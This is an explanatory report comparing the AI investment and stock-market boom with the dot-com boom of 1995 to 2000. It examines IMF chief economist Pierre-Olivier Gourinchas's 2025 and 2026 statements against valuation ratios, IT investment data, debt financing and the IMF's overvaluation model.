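# Gourinchas's January 2026 comparison of the AI boom with the dot-com boom

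## The dot-com boom and crash, and how booms are measured

The dot-com boom was a rise in the share prices of US internet and telecommunications companies, together with a surge in business spending on computers, software and networks. It ran from 1995 to March 2000. Share prices then fell for two and a half years, and the US economy had a short recession in 2001. By September 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the likeness between the dot-com boom and the artificial intelligence (AI) boom had become "impossible to ignore". In January 2026 the Financial Times quoted Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as saying that markets were "not yet at the levels of market frothiness" of the dot-com period, but that there were reasons for concern.

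Comparing the two booms assumes that we know when the dot-com boom peaked and that the same ratios mean roughly the same thing 25 years apart. Both assumptions hold well enough to make the comparison useful, but a poorly chosen date or ratio can make it very misleading.

The IMF lends to governments in financial difficulty and reviews its member countries' economies, which it calls surveillance. It publishes its main forecast, the World Economic Outlook (WEO), in full each April and October, with shorter updates in January and July. Its Global Financial Stability Report covers risks in the financial system. IMF staff write the WEO, largely from what they learn in consultations with member countries, and its views are theirs and not necessarily those of the Executive Directors or their governments, according to the front matter of the *World Economic Outlook* (IMF, 2025). The chief economist,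 formally the Economic Counsellor and Director of Research, oversees the analysis. Gourinchas had left for academia by July 7, 2026, when the IMF named Silvana Tenreyro to succeed him as chief economist (Shalal, 2026, *IMF appoints Silvana Tenreyro as chief economist, head of research*). Tenreyro, a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, was due to start on August 10 (Diamante, 2026, *Cómo piensa la tucumana que ocupará un cargo importante en el FMI*).

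### From 1995 to the trough of 2002

Most accounts of the boom follow the Nasdaq Composite, an index of more than 3,000 shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, which has a high concentration of technology companies. The index weights shares by company market value, so the biggest companies affect it most. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies from all industries, shows how far the boom reached beyond technology.

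The Nasdaq index stood at 752 at the end of 1994, according to Macrotrends' *NASDAQ Composite Index*. It doubled over the next three years, then gained 40% in 1998 and 86% in 1999. On March 10, 2000, it closed at 5,048.62, 6.7 times its level at the end of 1994. Two thirds of that climb, counted in index points, came in the last fourteen months. Nasdaq announced in a press release (2000) that the index had passed 5,000 only 48 trading days after it first passed 4,000. Goldman Sachs, in a short history of the bubble, put the value of shares listed on Nasdaq at 11% of the value of those on the New York Stock Exchange in 1990 and 80% in December 1999. Many of the newest internet companies had never made a profit.

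The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its policy rate three times in the autumn of 1998, after the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Goldman Sachs lists the resulting abundance of money among the causes of the dot-com boom's final surge. The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* lists six increases between June 30, 1999 and May 16, 2000, which took the rate from 4.75% to 6.50%. In its statement of August 24, 1999, the Federal Reserve (1999) pointed to strong domestic demand and a very tight labor market, and judged that the easy money of the previous autumn was no longer consistent with an expansion without inflation. Gourinchas cited this increase of 175 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the IMF's *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (2025), his foreword to the October 2025 WEO, as an example of how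 a boom can require a central bank to raise rates even before it ends.

The Nasdaq reached its low of 1,114.11 on October 9, 2002, 78% below its peak. The S&P 500 fell by less. AP (2013) gave its decline as 44%, measured between the dates of the Nasdaq's peak and low, while Fox Business' *History of bear markets since 1929* gives the usual figure of 49%, measured from the S&P 500's own peak later in March 2000. The Nasdaq did not regain its peak until April 2015, as Fortune (2015) reported.

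Business investment peaked in the fourth quarter of 2000, three quarters after share prices, according to a chart in Econbrowser's *Imagine*, a 2026 blog post on the same comparison. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private body that dates US recessions, placed the recession that followed between March and November 2001 in its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement October 21, 2003* (2003). At eight months, it was shorter than the average of eleven for the other recessions since the Second World War. It was also shallow. On the figures available in early 2003, inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP) fell by 0.6% over three quarters, which the George W. Bush administration's *Economic Report of the President* (2003) put at about a quarter of the usual decline.

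Despite its size, the crash did little to output, largely because households kept spending. According to a congressional study, *Economic Repercussions of the Stock Market Bubble*, consumers had caused most postwar recessions by cutting back, whereas this one came from a plunge in business investment while consumption rose. The Fed also helped by cutting its rate eleven times in 2001 alone, to 1.75%.

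The recession was mild in terms of output, but workers fared worse. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 17, 2003* (2003) notes that unemployment had risen from 5.6% to 6.4% since the recession ended, because all the growth in output had come from higher productivity. In September 2003 there were still 2.7 million fewer jobs than in February 2001.

### Which date is the eve of the crash

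For share prices, the eve of the crash means the period from late 1999 to March 2000. A single date would be too narrow because companies report earnings quarterly and many statistics appear only once a year. The figures closest to the peak are those for the end of 1999 and the first quarter of 2000.

By the end of 2000 the Nasdaq had lost 51% from its peak, and by the end of 2001 it had lost 61%. The S&P 500 closed 2000 at 1,320 and 2001 at 1,148, according to the US government table *Stock Prices and Yields*. So if a ratio labelled "the dot-com bubble" dates from 2001, comparing it with a 2026 ratio means comparing the AI boom with a market well into its fall. If the ratio is share values to output, the error makes the AI boom look more extreme relative to the dot-com boom than it is. With price-earnings ratios, the error can make the AI boom look less extreme, because profits collapse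 in a recession, and if they fall faster than share prices, the ratio rises during the crash.

Investment peaked at the end of 2000, so a different date applies to it. The right period for technology spending is the full year 2000.

### The measures

The price-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by the company's yearly earnings per share, or an index's value divided by the yearly earnings behind it. In 1995, as the boom began, earnings on the S&P 500 were 6.09% of its price, according to *Common Stock Prices and Yields* (2003), another government table. That is equivalent to a price-earnings ratio of about 16, meaning investors paid about $16 for each dollar of yearly profit. The ratio can mislead because one year's profit may be unusually high or low, and a boom that raises profits can make expensive shares look reasonably priced. The ratio also depends on whether it uses last year's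 actual earnings or next year's forecast, because forecasts tend to be optimistic in a boom.

The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), also called the Shiller ratio, addresses the first of those problems by dividing price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the last ten years. An index at 3,000 with earnings of 150 in the latest year and an average of 100 over ten years has an ordinary ratio of 20 and a CAPE of 30. CAPE is the better guide if the latest profits do not last, but if companies have become lastingly more profitable, it overstates how expensive their shares are. It also does not account for the level of interest rates.

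The ratio of market capitalization to output is the total value of listed shares divided by a year's GDP. It doesn't use profits, which is a strength when profits are in dispute. But large American companies earn much of their money abroad, which raises their market value without raising US GDP. The ratio also excludes unlisted companies, which in 2025 included OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Some ratio of this kind is necessary because plain dollar totals exaggerate the gap between the two booms. Oman Observer's *AI boom vs dot-com boom* compared the chipmaker Nvidia's value of more than $4.5 trillion in late 2025 with about $500 billion each for Cisco, Microsoft and Intel at their dot-com peaks, a gap of nine to one. But US GDP in current dollars tripled between 2000 and 2025, so relative to the size of the economy the gap is still large but closer to three to one.

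Investment in information technology (IT) as a share of GDP measures the boom in real spending rather than in prices. The numerator here is the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) yearly series *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*, and the denominator is the BEA's *Gross Domestic Product*. For 2025, GDP is the BEA's April 2026 figure.

| Year | Nasdaq Composite at year-end | IT investment ($ billion) | GDP ($ billion) | IT investment as share of GDP |
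|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1,052 | 254 | 7,640 | 3.3% |
| 1999 | 4,069 | 396 | 9,631 | 4.1% |
| 2000 | 2,471 | 451 | 10,251 | 4.4% |
| 2001 | 1,950 | 424 | 10,582 | 4.0% |
| 2002 | 1,336 | 389 | 10,929 | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 10,466 | 1,079 | 26,055 | 4.1% |
| 2024 | 19,373 (December 19) | 1,194 | 29,298 | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 23,195 (December 12) | 1,381 | 30,762 | 4.5% |

The same column can make AI investment look smaller or larger than dot-com investment, depending on whether one compares the level of the share, its total increase or how fast it rose in a single year. The share was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2000. But it rose much more in the dot-com boom, by 1.1 percentage points from 1995 to 2000, compared with only about a third of a point from 2022 to 2025. The rise of 0.4 points in 2025 alone was larger than that of any single year from 1995 to 2000.

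The comparison also depends on which spending is counted. The official series includes all business software and equipment, whether or not it is related to AI, but excludes the buildings that house the servers. A column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) cites the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, who put AI spending at 1.2% of GDP, against 1% for telecommunications at the peak of that boom. The columnist replied that other companies were also buying computers and software in the 1990s, and that total technology spending rose far more then. Counting only telecommunications therefore makes the 1990s boom look smaller than it was.

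The last two measures concern how companies pay for what they build. Leverage is a company's debt divided by its assets, its shareholders' equity or its yearly earnings. A company with $40 billion of debt, $100 billion of assets and $20 billion of yearly earnings has debt equal to 40% of its assets and two times its earnings. The figure can leave out obligations held outside the company, such as the debts of a separate company that builds a data center and rents it to the first. When leverage is measured against the market value of equity, it falls as share prices rise, so companies look safest when prices peak. After 2000, telecommunications companies' debt that had seemed manageable quickly became unmanageable.

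Free cash flow is the cash a company takes in from its operations minus its capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets such as data centers and chips. It can turn negative while reported profits are healthy, because a company pays for a data center up front but its accountants spread the cost over years. A negative figure doesn't distinguish waste, such as a fiber-optic network that will fail, from a good investment that has yet to pay off, such as Amazon-style spending ahead of demand.

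### The AI boom to the end of 2025

The present boom dates from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By August 2025, 55% of people in the United States and 37% of workers used generative AI tools, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026). Businesses were slower to adopt AI. Just under 10% told the Census Bureau in September 2025 that they had used it in the previous two weeks, up from 3.7% two years before, according to O'Trakoun's *Seeing Double* (2025), written for the Richmond Fed. Worldwide corporate investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University figures cited by Fortune. US data center construction almost tripled after inflation between late 2022 and mid-2025, according to O'Trakoun's data. In the 1990s, construction of communications facilities stayed flat until 1999. The St. Louis Fed found that AI-related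 investment added more to US growth in 2025 than IT investment had during the dot-com boom. Among listed US companies, all of the growth in capital and research spending in 2025 came from the largest firms that spoke positively about AI, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026).

The Nasdaq Composite has risen about as fast in the AI boom as it did early in the dot-com boom. It closed at 23,195 on December 12, 2025, 2.2 times its level at the end of 2022, according to Nasdaq data. In the first three years of the dot-com boom, it rose to 2.1 times its starting level. Counting from those starting points, the end of 2025 corresponds to the end of 1997, before the steep part of the dot-com climb. But part of the recent rise was recovery, because the index had lost a third of its value in 2022, compared with only 3% in 1994. Measured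 from the end of 2021, it gained 48% in four years.

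## What Gourinchas said in October 2025 and January 2026

Gourinchas compared the AI and dot-com booms on October 14, 2025 and again on January 19, 2026, when the IMF published new forecasts. His view of share prices barely changed, but in October he said that companies were not using debt to pay for the AI boom, and in January he named debt as a concern.

### October 14, 2025

At the IMF's press conference that day, Gourinchas said there were "echoes" of the late 1990s in the surge of technology investment, as Quartz (2025) reported. His next remark, *‘It was the internet then, it is AI now’*, became the headline of an Associated Press report by Rugaber (2025). The IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025) covers two ways the boom could turn out badly. Strong demand could push up prices and force central banks to raise interest rates, or share prices could fall sharply and reduce household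 spending and business investment.

In a blog post of the same day, *Global Economic Outlook Shows Modest Change Amid Policy Shifts and Complex Forces*, Gourinchas (2025) called a further rise in tariffs the main risk to the world economy at the time. He put the AI boom first among four other risks, ahead of China's property slump, government debt and political pressure on central banks.

His most specific comparison of the two booms was in the Financial Times' *AI investment boom shielding US from sharp slowdown, says IMF* (2025). He said the United States was "not yet at the levels of the surge investment" of the dot-com boom, and that share valuations were not yet as stretched. He added, "But we're maybe half, or two-thirds of the way there." The "maybe" marks this as a rough guess. He gave one estimate for investment and valuations together and didn't name a measure for either.

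Much of what he told the Financial Times was about inflation. When share prices rise, households feel richer and spend more, and companies invest more. This adds to demand immediately, but the new technology has yet to raise what the economy can produce; "it's promises about the future", he said. Demand that grows faster than production pushes up prices, so Gourinchas expected the boom to limit how far the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates. He still forecast cuts of another three quarters of a percentage point over 2025 and 2026. In his blog post he went further and warned of rate increases "just as in the late 1990s", a line that Axios' *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth* (2025) highlighted.

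In a Reuters interview, which the insurance trade publication Carrier Management reprinted, Gourinchas also said that a dot-com-style bust might come but was unlikely to bring down the financial system. "This is not financed by debt," he said, so shareholders would bear the losses if prices fell, and those losses would not necessarily spread to banks. He said a fall in AI shares could make investors more cautious in general, which could lower the prices of other assets and put stress on financial firms other than banks, but he called this "not a direct link".

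His argument depends on who loses money when an investment fails. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and turns out to be worth $5 billion. If shareholders paid for all of it, they lose $5 billion and then spend less, but there is little further damage. If they put in only $3 billion and lenders supplied the other $7 billion, the shareholders lose all $3 billion and the lenders lose $2 billion. The lenders may then lend less to everyone else, and if they borrowed the money themselves, their creditors are at risk too. Reuters made the same contrast with 2008, when heavy borrowing against US property brought down several large banks.

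Reuters also reported Gourinchas as saying that investment in 1999, too, came from cash-rich technology companies and did not depend on borrowing. That is at best half right, because it fits the many internet companies that raised their money by selling shares but not the heavily indebted telecommunications companies. The dot-com boom is therefore a poor example of a boom without debt.

The IMF's forecast, published the same day, was less reassuring. In the first chapter of the October 2025 WEO, the IMF's *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* (2025), staff wrote that an AI bust "could rival the dot-com crash of 2000–01 in severity". They reasoned that a few technology companies dominated the share indices and that private credit (loans from funds and other non-banks) was paying for "much of the industry's expansion". They also wrote that a drop in technology shares could have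 "systemic implications", a possibility Gourinchas had played down to Reuters.

As a statement about the industry, Gourinchas's "not financed by debt" was already too strong on the day he said it. He may have been thinking of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which could then pay for most of their data centers from profits, while the staff were describing the whole industry, including smaller developers that could not. That reading is charitable, because neither he nor the staff limited their remarks to companies of a particular size.

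### January 19, 2026

The IMF presented its January update at the National Bank of Belgium in Brussels. By then the AI boom had moved to the front of its list of risks. The summary of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) lists a loss of faith in AI's productivity gains before it mentions trade. The boom was also one reason the IMF raised its forecast for US growth in 2026 to 2.4%, from 2.1% in October. The IMF estimated that technology investment had added about 0.3 percentage points to annualized US growth over the first three quarters of 2025.

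That day the Financial Times published his remark that markets were "not yet" at dot-com levels of frothiness, though there were reasons for concern. The fuller comparison is in a blog post that he wrote with Tobias Adrian, the IMF's financial counsellor, and published the same morning. They compared the AI boom with the years 1995 to 2000 on five points:

| Measure, for the United States | AI boom compared with the dot-com boom |
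|---|---|
| IT investment as a share of GDP | Broadly similar level, reached more gradually, with a marked acceleration only in 2025 |
| Share values relative to output | Rose at a similar pace |
| Price-earnings ratios | Rose less |
| Company earnings | More robust |
| Potential overvaluation of the broad share index | About half |

The middle three rows amount to one finding. If share values have grown as fast relative to the economy as they did in the 1990s, but price-earnings ratios have grown less, then profits must have grown more this time. So the milder assessment of share prices depends on profits staying high.

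Gourinchas called the overvaluation "modest so far" compared with the dot-com episode, according to the IMF's *Press Conference on the Release of the January 2026 World Economic Outlook* (2026). "Modest" is a generous description of half the dot-com figure, given how extreme prices were in early 2000. But the estimate is consistent with his October range, which had half as its lower end, so if anything he had become slightly more reassuring about share prices.

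### The wording and source of the "frothiness" remark

"Frothiness" is an informal market term for prices that enthusiasm has pushed above what profits can justify. Gourinchas's January remark was only about markets, whereas in October he had said "not yet" about both investment and valuations. By January he could hardly have said "not yet" about the level of investment, since he put it at roughly the dot-com level in his own blog post.

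Gourinchas is often paraphrased as saying that markets were "still far from" dot-com levels, which is a stronger claim than his statement that they were not there yet. A market at 90% of the dot-com extreme has not yet reached it but is not far from it. The paraphrase also fits badly with his other statements. He put the distance covered at half or two thirds in October and the overvaluation at about half in January, and someone with those estimates would not naturally call the remaining distance far. Dropping the "yet" also removes the suggestion that prices may still get there. Quoting only the first half of his remark, without his reasons for concern, makes it sound even more reassuring.

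It is less clear where he said it. The word "frothiness" is not in the IMF's transcript of the Brussels press conference. *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short*, a short item from the US payments news site PYMNTS, places the remark in "a press briefing on the report". It also quotes a full sentence from Gourinchas, also missing from the transcript, about the risk of a market correction if hopes for AI's productivity and profits go unmet. The quotation uses the British spelling "realised", which suggests that the item's writer took it from a British source, most likely the Financial Times. A Korean account, The Financial News' *IMF warns global economy could be shaken if AI boom falters* (2026), relies on the Financial Times of January 19.

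There may have been a second briefing. Fintool, a financial research site and not a strong source, reports that Gourinchas told "reporters Monday" that the world economy was "coming out ahead" of earlier expectations, words that are also missing from the transcript. The IMF could have briefed journalists separately before it published, and the Financial Times could have heard the remark there or in its own interview. These accounts don't show where he made the remark, so it is safest to attribute it simply to the Financial Times.

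### IT investment as a share of GDP

The October and January statements on investment don't contradict each other, because the first is about how much investment rose as a share of GDP during each boom and the second is about how high that share stood. In October, Reuters reported that the AI boom was smaller than the dot-com boom, citing IMF figures that AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022, compared with a rise of 1.2% between 1995 and 2000. In January, Gourinchas and Adrian compared IT investment as a share of GDP with its level during the dot-com boom, and wrote that it was "broadly similar to levels then".

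The Bureau of Economic Analysis series used above shows how both can be true.

| IT investment as a share of US GDP | Dot-com boom, 1995 to 2000 | AI boom, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the first year | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Share in the last year | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Rise, official series (percentage points) | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| Rise, IMF figures of October 2025 (percentage points) | 1.2 | under 0.4 |
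| Average rise per year, official series (percentage points) | 0.21 | 0.12 |

American businesses' spending on computers and software reached almost the same share of GDP in both booms because it started much higher in the AI boom. In 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected their budgets, businesses were already spending as large a share as in 1999.

The official series also comes close to both of the IMF's October figures. Reuters called the investment "AI-related", but that category barely existed in 1995, so the IMF probably used a broad measure of technology spending for both periods. The close match supports this but doesn't prove it.

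For the AI boom to match the dot-com boom's rise in IT investment as a share of GDP, that investment would have had to reach about 5.2% of GDP, or about $1.6 trillion, in 2025. It was $1.38 trillion, and the gap of some $220 billion is one measure of how much smaller the AI boom's boost to the economy had been. However, the AI boom had been building for three years, compared with five for the dot-com boom.

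Nearly all of the rise in IT investment's share of GDP came in the last of those three years. From 2022 to 2024, IT investment grew by 11% in current dollars and GDP by 12%, so the share slipped a little while AI stocks soared. In 2025, IT investment grew by 16% and GDP by 5%. EACCNY, the New York chapter of the European American Chamber of Commerce, cites an official figure of 16.5% growth in this spending in the year to the third quarter of 2025. The jump in 2025 is the late acceleration that Gourinchas and Adrian described, and a three-year average understates how fast investment was growing by the end.

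These figures don't support "half, or two-thirds of the way there" as a statement about investment. On the IMF's own numbers, investment had risen less than a third as much as in the dot-com boom, though its level had already reached the dot-com level. The fraction is easier to defend for valuations, which the January estimate put at about half. Gourinchas may have been loosely averaging investment and valuations, or speaking off the cuff.

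The IMF's January statements also differ on how unusual the level of IT investment was. In his opening remarks in Brussels, Gourinchas said that it had reached "an all-time high" as a share of US output. His blog post with Adrian called the share the highest since 2001, which implies that it had once been at least as high. Official figures published after January put the 2025 share less than a tenth of a percentage point above that of 2000. The gap is so small that data revisions, or the choice between quarterly and yearly figures, could put either year ahead. The blog post is more careful and the better one to cite.

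The rise is a better guide than the level to how much the boom has stimulated the economy, because spending already present in 2022 adds nothing to growth. It is also a rough guide to how far investment could fall. After 2000, the share fell from 4.4% to 3.6% in two years, reversing more than three quarters of the dot-com rise. If the same proportion of the AI boom's rise were reversed, investment would fall by less than 0.3% of GDP, compared with more than 0.8% then.

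That calculation may be too optimistic, because the rise in total IT investment is a net figure. If companies paid for AI partly by buying less of other technology, then AI spending itself has grown by more than 0.35% of GDP, and more than that could disappear. Quartz cited an estimate that AI capital expenditure would reach 2% of US GDP in 2025. Such estimates can include buildings and US companies' spending abroad, so they are not directly comparable with the IMF's figures, but they suggest that the amount at stake is larger than the net rise. Other kinds of investment were too weak to offset much of a fall in AI spending. IMF staff noted in the October chapter that spending on commercial and residential construction was falling, and that the surge in investment in equipment and intellectual property, including AI, was masking wider weakness. They thought total investment could drop rather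 sharply if AI disappointed.

The comparison also covers only the United States. The IMF saw signs that technology investment was lifting activity in Spain and the United Kingdom, but on a smaller scale. Asian economies gained mainly by exporting chips and other equipment. The boom would look smaller as a share of world GDP, and measuring it against US GDP leaves out the Asian factories that depend on it.

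### Debt becomes a concern

Gourinchas had earlier said that the boom was free of debt, but in January he and Adrian wrote that "debt financing is becoming more prevalent, increasing leverage". They said this leverage could make the damage worse if AI failed to earn the expected returns or if credit became more expensive. They also thought the borrowing might continue because advanced chips may need frequent replacement, which would reduce companies' profits and increase their need to borrow.

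He explained the change more fully in Brussels, when Alessandra Migliaccio of Bloomberg News asked which signs of a bursting bubble the IMF was watching for. Gourinchas answered that valuations and profitability still looked "actually pretty good" compared with the dot-com episode. Many of the companies investing in AI were "actually quite profitable", he said, and their earnings had covered a large part of their spending so far. But their planned investment would "vastly exceed the cash flow" they had. They would need outside money, some of it debt, and "that's when things become a little bit more dangerous". He said the IMF was watching for rising leverage, opaque financing arrangements, and uncertainty about who would bear the losses in a correction.

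His October and January remarks can be partly reconciled because they refer to different periods. In October he was describing how companies had paid for the boom up to then, and in January he still credited profits with much of that. His new worry was about future bills. But this doesn't fully reconcile the remarks, because the IMF was also reporting strain that had already appeared. In the financial stability section of the January update, staff pointed to high debt ratios at some AI companies and a rise in the cost of insuring their debt against default. They were also concerned about circular deals, in which AI companies invest in one another while also securing future orders from one another. Such deals make it harder to tell who owns what and what it is worth. Staff also noted that share prices had become more volatile in November, as investors began to doubt the returns on AI.

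Gourinchas did not explicitly withdraw his October conclusion that a bust need not spread to the financial system. But he had based it on the absence of debt, and it is much weaker without that premise. By January his position was closer to what IMF staff had written in October than to what he had told Reuters on the same day. The comparison with the dot-com boom had therefore become less comforting in one respect. The estimate for share prices had not worsened, but the same fall in prices could now do more harm because lenders would share in the losses.

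Gourinchas's policy advice changed accordingly. In his foreword to the October WEO, which does not mention borrowing by AI companies, he had asked for clearer trade rules, sounder public finances and independent central banks. In January he and Adrian repeated much of that, but they also asked supervisors to make sure that banks and other lenders, "especially those exposed to the technology sector", apply strict lending standards.

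## Share prices against earnings and output in January 2026

Gourinchas's "not yet" was right about price-earnings ratios. In January 2026 the main versions of the ratio for the S&P 500 were below their early-2000 levels, though some not by much. But US shares were worth more relative to output than at the dot-com peak, because listed companies' profits had grown much faster than the economy.

| Measure, United States | Early 2000 | January 2026 |
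|---|---|---|
| S&P 500: price to forecast earnings | 25.2 | 22.1 |
| S&P 500: price to the past year's earnings | around 30 | about 25 |
| Technology sector: price to forecast earnings | around 50 | in the twenties |
| CAPE | about 44 | about 39 |
| Forecast earnings yield minus ten-year Treasury yield | −2.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Market capitalization to output | about 180% | 226% |
| Technology's weight in the S&P 500 | about 35% | 33.7% |

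The entries with "about" or "around" are estimates or the rounded figures in common use, and they can't support fine distinctions.

### Prices against earnings and interest rates

The forward price-earnings ratio divides an index by the profits that analysts expect over the next twelve months. For the S&P 500, it was 25.2 when the index peaked on March 24, 2000, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Guide to the Markets* (2026). On January 23, 2026, four days after Gourinchas's remark, it was 22.1, according to FactSet's weekly *Earnings Insight* (2026). That was well above the ten-year average of 18.8 but 12% below the ratio at the dot-com peak.

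The comparison makes shares in 2000 look less expensive than they were, because the earnings forecasts of that spring were far too high. Dividing share prices by what companies actually earned over the next twelve months gives a much higher ratio than 25.2. Nobody could know in January 2026 whether the new forecasts were any more accurate.

A ratio based on past profits avoids that problem. J.P. Morgan Asset Management lists forecast earnings of $320 per index share for 2026, a rise of 16.6%, which implies about $274 for 2025. The index began 2026 a little under 6,900, so its price was about 25 times 2025 earnings, compared with around 30 times past earnings in early 2000. But the $274 excludes many one-off charges, so the ratio based on the profits companies report in their accounts was higher and closer to the 2000 figure.

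The two booms differ most in the technology sector. Its forward price-to-earnings ratio was around 50 in March 2000. On March 31, 2026 it was 20.0, slightly above its twenty-year average of 18.7, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Technology shares had fallen by 9% since the start of the year, so the ratio was higher in January, but still roughly half its March 2000 level. "Not yet" therefore understates the difference between the booms on this measure.

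Shares also compare better with government bonds in the AI boom than they did in the dot-com boom. In March 2000 the forward ratio was 25.2, so a $100 share came with about $4 of expected yearly profit, an earnings yield of 4.0%. A ten-year US government bond yielded 6.2%, so investors in shares were accepting a yield more than two percentage points lower in the hope of growth. At the end of 2025 the earnings yield was 4.5%, based on FactSet's forward ratio of 22.0, and the bond yielded 4.2%. The comparison is crude, because profits tend to rise with inflation and a bond's interest payments do not. Shares also look less attractive when compared with corporate bonds. At the end of March 2026 the S&P 500's earnings yield was 0.3 points below the yield on medium-grade corporate bonds, whereas over thirty years it had averaged 0.7 points above.

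Among the earnings measures, CAPE, which uses ten years of profits, gives the least comforting comparison. It was 37.2 at the end of March 2026, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Share prices had fallen about 5% since the start of the year, so it would have been about 39 in January. The record, set in December 1999, is about 44, which puts the January estimate at nearly 90% of the dot-com peak.

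CAPE was much higher than the forward ratio because profits had grown quickly. CAPE divided share prices by average profits over the previous ten years, which included the much smaller profits of 2016 and 2017, while the forward ratio used the profits companies were expected to earn. At the end of March 2026, CAPE was 30% above its thirty-year average and the forward ratio was 15% above its own.

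Citi (2026) argued in January that valuations only "appear" elevated because of the mix of companies in the index, though it conceded that the forward ratio was in the top 5% of readings for the past fifteen years. The argument has some force in a comparison with 2012, when fast-growing technology companies made up less of the index, but little in a comparison with 2000, when technology's share was about the same as in 2026.

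### Prices against output

In a January 2026 IMF blog post, Gourinchas and Adrian wrote that US market capitalization had risen from 132% of output in 2001 to 226%. The 2001 figure dates from well into the dot-com crash, and the post does not give one for the peak. The peak can be estimated roughly from the S&P 500, which fell from a high of 1,527 in 2000 to 1,148 at the end of 2001. If the 132% is for the end of 2001, adjusting it for the fall in the index and the smaller GDP of 2000 gives a peak of about 180%.

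That estimate could be off by ten points or more in either direction. It would be lower if the 132% were an average for the whole of 2001, and higher if it included the many technology shares outside the S&P 500, which fell further. Under any reasonable assumptions, 226% is above the dot-com peak, but the gap is about a quarter. Comparing it with 2001 makes the gap look like 71%.

The measures disagree because they answer different questions, and a simple identity connects them:

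market capitalization / GDP = price-earnings ratio × (earnings / GDP)

The identity holds if all three terms cover the same companies. Market capitalization can rise relative to GDP because investors pay more for each dollar of profit or because profits rise relative to GDP.

In an invented example, the price-earnings ratio is 30 in one year and listed companies earn 4.4% of GDP, so the market is worth 30 × 4.4% = 132% of GDP. In a later year the ratio is 25 and companies earn 9% of GDP, so the market is worth 225% of GDP. Share prices have fallen by a sixth relative to profits but risen by 70% relative to output, because profits have roughly doubled as a share of output.

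Applying the S&P 500's forward ratios to the whole market gives a rough version with real figures.

| | March 2000 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market capitalization to output | about 180% | 226% | up by about a quarter |
| Forward price-earnings ratio | 25.2 | 22.1 | down 12% |
| Implied forecast earnings to output | about 7% | about 10% | up by more than 40% |

The last row is too rough to quote as a statistic, because many smaller companies in 2000 had no profits and the S&P 500's ratio does not describe them. But the direction is clear and matches what Gourinchas and Adrian wrote about robust earnings.

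Foreign profits also inflate the ratio of share prices to output. Companies in the S&P 500 made about 40% of their sales abroad, and those in its technology sector made 52%, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. The ratio is therefore the weakest of the measures here for judging whether shares were too expensive. It is more useful for judging how much wealth a fall in share prices could destroy relative to the size of the economy, which is how Gourinchas and Adrian used it.

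### The IMF's estimate of overvaluation

The IMF judged potential overvaluation to be "only about half" that of the dot-com episode, but neither the blog post nor the IMF's January update explains how staff arrived at this judgment. The most likely source is a pair of figures that Adrian, a co-author of the blog post, gave in October 2025. He said the IMF considered the market about 10% overvalued, half the estimated 20% in 1999, according to Fitzgerald (2025), in *Global markets are shrugging off uncertainty amid volatility, IMF says*. No IMF document confirms the link.

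The IMF (2025) described the method behind the October figure in that month's Global Financial Stability Report. *Technical Note on Asset Valuation Models*, by Antoshin, Deghi and colleagues (2019), sets out the underlying model.

The model begins with the textbook idea that a share is worth the dividends it will pay, discounted to the present:

price = next year's dividend / (cost of capital − dividend growth)

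The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors demand. It consists of the long-term interest rate plus an equity risk premium, the extra return for bearing the risk of shares. The long-term interest rate in turn consists of the short-term rates that investors expect plus a term premium, the extra return for tying money up. Antoshin and colleagues then assume that expected short-term rates are about equal to expected dividend growth, so that the two cancel out. This leaves:

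price = next year's dividend / (term premium + equity risk premium)

In a made-up example, a share will pay $3 next year, the term premium is 1% and the equity risk premium is 5%. The share is worth $3 / 0.06 = $50. If the equity risk premium is 4% instead, the share is worth $60. A difference of one percentage point in the equity risk premium, which nobody can observe, therefore changes the fair price by 20%, twice the overvaluation the IMF was trying to measure.

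IMF staff handle this by using observable stand-ins. They replace dividends with analysts' profit forecasts for the next 12 and 18 months. For the equity risk premium, they use the spread between analysts' forecasts, on the reasoning that more disagreement means more risk. For the term premium, they use the gap between long-term and three-month government bond yields. They then use a regression to find the combination of these stand-ins that best matches past share prices. The predicted price is the fair value, and the difference between it and the actual price is the overvaluation or undervaluation.

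Each quantity has several possible stand-ins, so staff run the regression with every combination and average the results, giving more weight to the combinations that fit better. In the 2025 version, they also draw random samples from the previous five years of weekly data, which produces 3,600 estimates of fair value for each date. They then divide the average fair price by forecast earnings to get a fair price-earnings ratio.

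In October 2025 the S&P 500's actual forward ratio was at about the 96th percentile since 1990, meaning that it had been lower about 96% of the time. The fair ratio was at about the 81st. The IMF put the overvaluation at "about 10 percentage points" and did not explain why this differs from the 15-point gap between those percentiles. The units are also unclear. The accompanying chart's axis is in percentile points, but according to the note below it, the chart shows a percent difference between actual and fair value. A gap of 15 percentile points could correspond to a small or a large difference in price. Fitzgerald reported that Adrian treated the 10 as a percentage, which is the more natural reading. In that case, a forward ratio of 22.1 implies a fair ratio of about 20.

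The estimate was probably still current in January. The IMF (2026) used the model again in its April Global Financial Stability Report and found that US shares had still been above fair value, but well below past extremes, before war broke out in the Middle East in late February. Most of the gains in rich countries' share prices since October had come from better profit expectations, which raise the fair value along with the price.

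### How sensitive the estimate is

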